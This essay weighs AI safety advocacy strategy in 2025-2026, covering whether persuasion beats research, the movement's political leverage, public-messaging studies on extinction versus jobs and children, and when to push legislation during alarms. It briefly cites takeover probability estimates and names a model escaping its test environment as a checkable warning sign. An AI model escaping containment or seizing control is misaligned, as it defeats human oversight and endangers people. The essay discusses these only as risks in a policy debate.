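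### Does persuasion now do more good than research?

People who want more persuasion argue that AI companies and governments already ignore cheap, well-understood precautions, so further research would go unused too. They cite an estimate that US AI governance has 3.6 researchers for every advocate. They also point to Ryan Greenblatt of the research group Redwood Research, who put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% if the world tries no harder than it does now and about 7% under a strong international agreement that slows development. Greenblatt later raised the second figure to about 19%, which cut the estimated benefit of an agreement from 38 percentage points to 26. That benefit is still large, but the size of the revision shows how rough the estimates are. They are also estimates of what a whole agreement would achieve, and one more advocate would make an agreement only slightly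 more likely.

Persuasion is slow, too. In a study by David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, ten-minute doorstep conversations shifted attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, roughly enough to move someone from the 50th to the 53rd percentile. A half-hour meeting with a minister's adviser may do no better. Advocates reply that such small effects are a reason to hold many meetings, which requires more advocates.

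The two kinds of work also depend on each other. British officials could take Mythos seriously partly because their institute had tested it, and a rule with a capability threshold is useless without a good test. In late 2026, with Congress listening, extra persuasion is probably more useful. But the Senate talks in September broke down over how far a law should go, not over whether AI was dangerous, so persuading more senators to worry wouldn't have settled the dispute.

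### Does the movement have any leverage?

Leicht argued in 2025 that politicians had little reason to put AI safety first, however good the arguments. Voters approved of regulation in polls but ranked other problems higher. Democrats were linked to AI safety closely enough to provoke Republicans, but they didn't campaign on it. That left the quiet bipartisan deals that Congress makes on subjects that draw little attention, and these work only for cheap policies. Once a policy costs a lot, one side can gain by publicizing it.

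Parts of this picture changed in 2026. A majority of midterm voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, and Democrats led the calls for action in September, although Leicht had seen little hope that they would prioritise the issue that year. In August the host of the ChinaTalk podcast, introducing an interview with Leicht, said AI's political prominence felt very different from six months earlier. The industry's money also proved less decisive than many feared. One super PAC, a group that can spend unlimited sums on elections, had raised over $100 million and entered nearly 30 races by June, but candidates who wanted AI safety rules were "far from silenced" in that month's primaries, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

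The core of the argument still holds. About 1% of Americans named technology as the top problem in September, and much of the new political interest in AI came from concern about electricity bills. Leicht had warned safety groups against relying on that kind of support. If they join environmentalists against data centres, or threatened industries against automation, opponents can blame them for any badly designed rules that follow. Leicht saw a similar risk in ambitious state bills and thought the likely gains were too small to justify it. That judgement looks weaker now that California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on frontier models, though the laws' effect on the most dangerous systems is still unknown.

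### Should extinction come first?

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) favour the kind of alliance that Leicht distrusts. They argue that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to care about dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They therefore want campaigners to start with harms people can picture, then use the resulting pressure to push for broad measures such as safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability.

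An October 2025 survey of 1,063 Americans tested 18 messages, three for each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, which each showed four randomly chosen messages and asked which would make them most likely and least likely to act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk did worst overall, and came last or second to last with most groups.

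The method measures only relative appeal, so extinction could rank last even if it would move 35 people in 100 and jobs would move 40. Three messages are also few to represent a theme, and one badly received line about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health. Respondents said what might move them, but they may not act on it, and in focus groups people who worried about their jobs rarely saw this as a political matter.

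A British trial came closer to measuring behaviour. Social Change Lab, which studies social movements, randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different AI harms. On its index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job loss 58 and extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. Extinction has ranked at or near the bottom in two studies in two countries, which is a fairly strong case against using it as an opening message for the general public.

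The evidence is mixed. In a pilot study by Noah Wilson, 52% of people became moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic AI risks after reading a three-minute article on superintelligence, and 56% became more supportive of federal regulation. An explanation may therefore persuade people when a slogan can't, but the pilot needs to be repeated, and raising concern is easier than getting people to act.

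Some critics of extinction messages also cite a finding from the Seismic Foundation, which studies public opinion on AI, that concern about loss of control fell from 67% to 36% in two years. This finding is doubtful. In November 2025, Trippenbach, who works at Seismic, and colleagues wrote that such concern was "holding steady" at around 60% in various polls, including Seismic's own five-country survey. Both claims can't be true if the same question was asked of similar samples, so the most likely explanation is different wording. In September 2026, Quinnipiac found that 73% of Americans were concerned about a threat to human survival. Even if concern did fall, that wouldn't show that the extinction warnings caused it.

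Much of the dispute arises because the evidence comes from different audiences. ControlAI talks to legislators about extinction in private meetings and gets about half of the undecided ones to sign. The message tests give members of the public only a sentence or two. A campaign could reasonably open differently with each group, as long as it doesn't hide its beliefs from either. The bigger gap in Trippenbach and colleagues' plan is the second step, because they admit that anger about chatbots and children might lead only to age limits on chatbots.

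### Acting at the peak

When attention arrives, policymakers are tempted to pass whatever is available. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warned that export controls and restricted releases could concentrate power in a few companies and agencies and draw money away from repairing vulnerable systems. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, expect later dangers to be harder than Mythos to handle with improvised policy. A law passed in haste can still last. California's legislature passed its consumer privacy law in about a week in 2018, to keep a stricter version off the ballot, and voters strengthened it two years later. But the legislature was working from the ballot measure, which had already been drafted.

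If one party pushes a law through during an alarm, the other party may also try to repeal it later. And the alarm may look foolish afterwards. Suppose the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade is 10%, the bottom of Evan Hubinger's range. The decade would then pass without extinction nine times out of ten, and most people would remember the warning as false. Advocates can limit the damage by stating probabilities and predicting smaller, earlier events that others can check, such as a model escaping its test environment, so that they have a track record before the decade ends.

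The argument against waiting is that another chance may not come. Eight days after Coxon's resignation, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) already described the window before the midterms as "essentially shut". With the values used earlier, a hasty law is worth 10 units and a prepared one 30. If both would have the same chance of passing, waiting is better only if the chance of another window is above one in three. If the hasty law would do net harm, waiting is better whatever that chance is, and a law that cancels state rules could do such harm. Rushing a narrow law with a fixed review date is more defensible, because its mistakes are easier to correct.

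Before the alarms of 2026, Leicht's *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* advised people to prepare for the period right after the midterms and to pass legislation before the next primaries. The presidential primaries begin in early 2028, which leaves a little over a year after the midterms, enough time to draft a bill from scratch only once.
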